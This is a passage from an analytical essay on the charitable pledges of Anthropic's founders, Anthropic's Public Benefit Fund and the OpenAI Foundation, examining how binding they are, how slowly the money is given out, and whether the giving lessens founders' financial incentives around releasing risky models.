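*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus repeats the seven founders' promise to give 80% of their stakes to good causes. At the offer price, a founder with $19.9 billion of shares would keep about $4 billion. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A founder who kept everything would break a public promise and lose considerable esteem, but charities could not sue for the money.

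The founders could not have given most of the shares away yet. An agreement made for the offering stops them from disposing of many of their shares for up to a year, though some could be released after about six months. They could presumably still have signed a binding contract to donate later. The pledge also lets them use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Donor-advised funds do not have to pay out anything in a given year, so a founder could fulfil the pledge years before a hospital or research group received any of the money.

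Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds one share for each share that newer employees pledge and three for each that longer-serving employees pledge. Based on a share price of $95, TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Most of these shares temporarily cannot be sold or given away.

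Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund separately and gave it 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company. Lichtenberg reports that these are Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters, so the Fund does not add to anyone's control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, which removes one of the uses Larks feared most.

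The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a starting level. TechCrunch reported that this level is the offer price of $83 a share, so the first increase could come at $124.50. The steps are similar to the rising brackets of the Windfall Clause, but the board can decide not to add anything. It is unclear whether each later step requires a rise of 50% over the previous step or a rise of half the original price. If the share price rose tenfold, the Fund could reach 15% of the company under the first reading and 41% under the second. Anthropic has said it will publish more about these milestones and about how the Fund is governed.

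Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, which is a limited liability company. It chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. That flexibility is useful when nobody knows what AI will do to the labour market. But this form also means that until the Fund pays money out, Anthropic has only moved the shares from one part of its own business to another. If the Fund never paid out, a displaced worker would have no claim. A large enough shareholder might be able to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, but shareholders are more likely to complain that the company gives away too much.

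Larks's objection applies more to the Fund than to the founders' pledge. The founders already own the shares they have pledged, so they could direct that money with or without a promise. The Fund takes 5% of the company from a wide group of shareholders and puts it under the control of the company's leaders. The four directors whom the trustees choose could insist on outside recipients if they sat together, but outsiders do not yet know whether these directors will have any special role in the Fund.

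### The largest charity in the United States

OpenAI's promise is much firmer, because the OpenAI Foundation's shares belong to a separate charity and Altman could not change his mind and take them for himself. KPBS (2025) reported that California and Delaware reviewed the 2025 restructuring partly because OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* adds that California obtained commitments about using charitable assets for their intended purpose.

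In a tax filing, OpenAI valued the Foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion for its right to receive more. The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the increase made the Foundation the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

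The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. In 2025 it made grants of about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of $167 billion. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. Its initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks has no deadline, and would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

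Slow giving is partly excusable. The Foundation has a small staff, its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet listed, and it could easily waste $8 billion by giving it away in a hurry. But one advantage of replacing the profit cap was that the Foundation would have money before AGI arrives, and slow giving could lose that advantage.

Some of the grants show little sign of serving OpenAI's business. In October the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community groups, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says the groups may use any company's AI tools or none. But the grants encourage nonprofits to explore AI, which could help the industry as a whole.

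The Foundation's safety programme could create conflicts of interest. In March, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would support independent testing of AI models and stronger industry standards. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the programme, and Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Zaremba knows the technology well and may choose excellent projects. But researchers who depend on his grants would have a reason to go easy on OpenAI's models, and he would have a reason to overlook researchers who don't. Jacob Trefethen, who heads the disease programme, came from an outside grant-maker, and his grants are less likely to affect OpenAI's reputation for safety.

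The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently. KPBS reported that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked in 2025 what safeguards would preserve that independence. The attorneys general could act if the Foundation spent its money on something plainly outside its mission, but they could do little about its choice between two respectable research groups, because the mission's wording, "benefits all of humanity", covers both. Critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) count 20 concessions that the attorneys general won from OpenAI, but the one they consider most important, the rule about safety decisions, covers how OpenAI uses its power rather than how it spends its money.

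### What giving changes for the giver

In dollars, a founder who gives away $16 billion of $20 billion makes a much larger sacrifice than most people ever will, but the remaining $4 billion still buys almost anything a person could want for themselves. The $16 billion is valuable to the founder mainly because it can change the world in ways the founder cares about, and under the pledge the founder still decides how to use it.

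The pledge may therefore do less to reduce bias than it seems. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, so a $1 rise in the share price adds about $240 million to the value of each founder's stake. After giving away 80%, the founder keeps $48 million of that, and $192 million goes to causes the founder has chosen. A founder who cares half as much about those causes as about their own wealth would still value the rise at $144 million. One who cares about both equally would value it at the full $240 million, and would have the same financial reason as before to release a risky model. The pledge could thus have the least effect on the most sincere philanthropists, who may even find it easier to take the risk because they can tell themselves that the money will save lives.

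A donation would do more to protect a founder's judgment if it were irrevocable and if the recipient sold the shares soon afterwards. The founder would then have no reason to want a high price for those shares. It would also help if somebody else chose the recipients, so that the founder couldn't look forward to spending the proceeds on favourite projects. None of the three schemes does all of this. No individual can claim the OpenAI Foundation's shares, but the foundation still holds most of them, and people close to the company direct much of its spending.

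Kolodny's distinction between personal and impersonal reasons leads to a similar conclusion. A founder's wish to cure Alzheimer's disease may be admirable, and the benefit to patients counts as an impersonal reason because the cure would be good for everyone. But the fact that this founder would provide it adds nothing to that reason. If a public health agency or a different donor would spend the same money just as well, the founder's preference for spending it personally is as much a personal reason as a preference for a larger house.

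Most of the giving so far has therefore exchanged one kind of private gain for another. The founders would give up wealth they could hardly spend, gain esteem for their generosity, and keep both their philanthropic power and the controlling vote. This is still a good exchange for the public, since research on Alzheimer's helps far more people than another mansion. The giving also weakens the complaint that developers profit from a risk they impose on everyone else, provided the money reaches the people who bear the risk. But even an extremely generous founder can be the wrong person to control a dangerous technology, so the pledges give the public no reason to think that the founders' leadership makes anyone safer.
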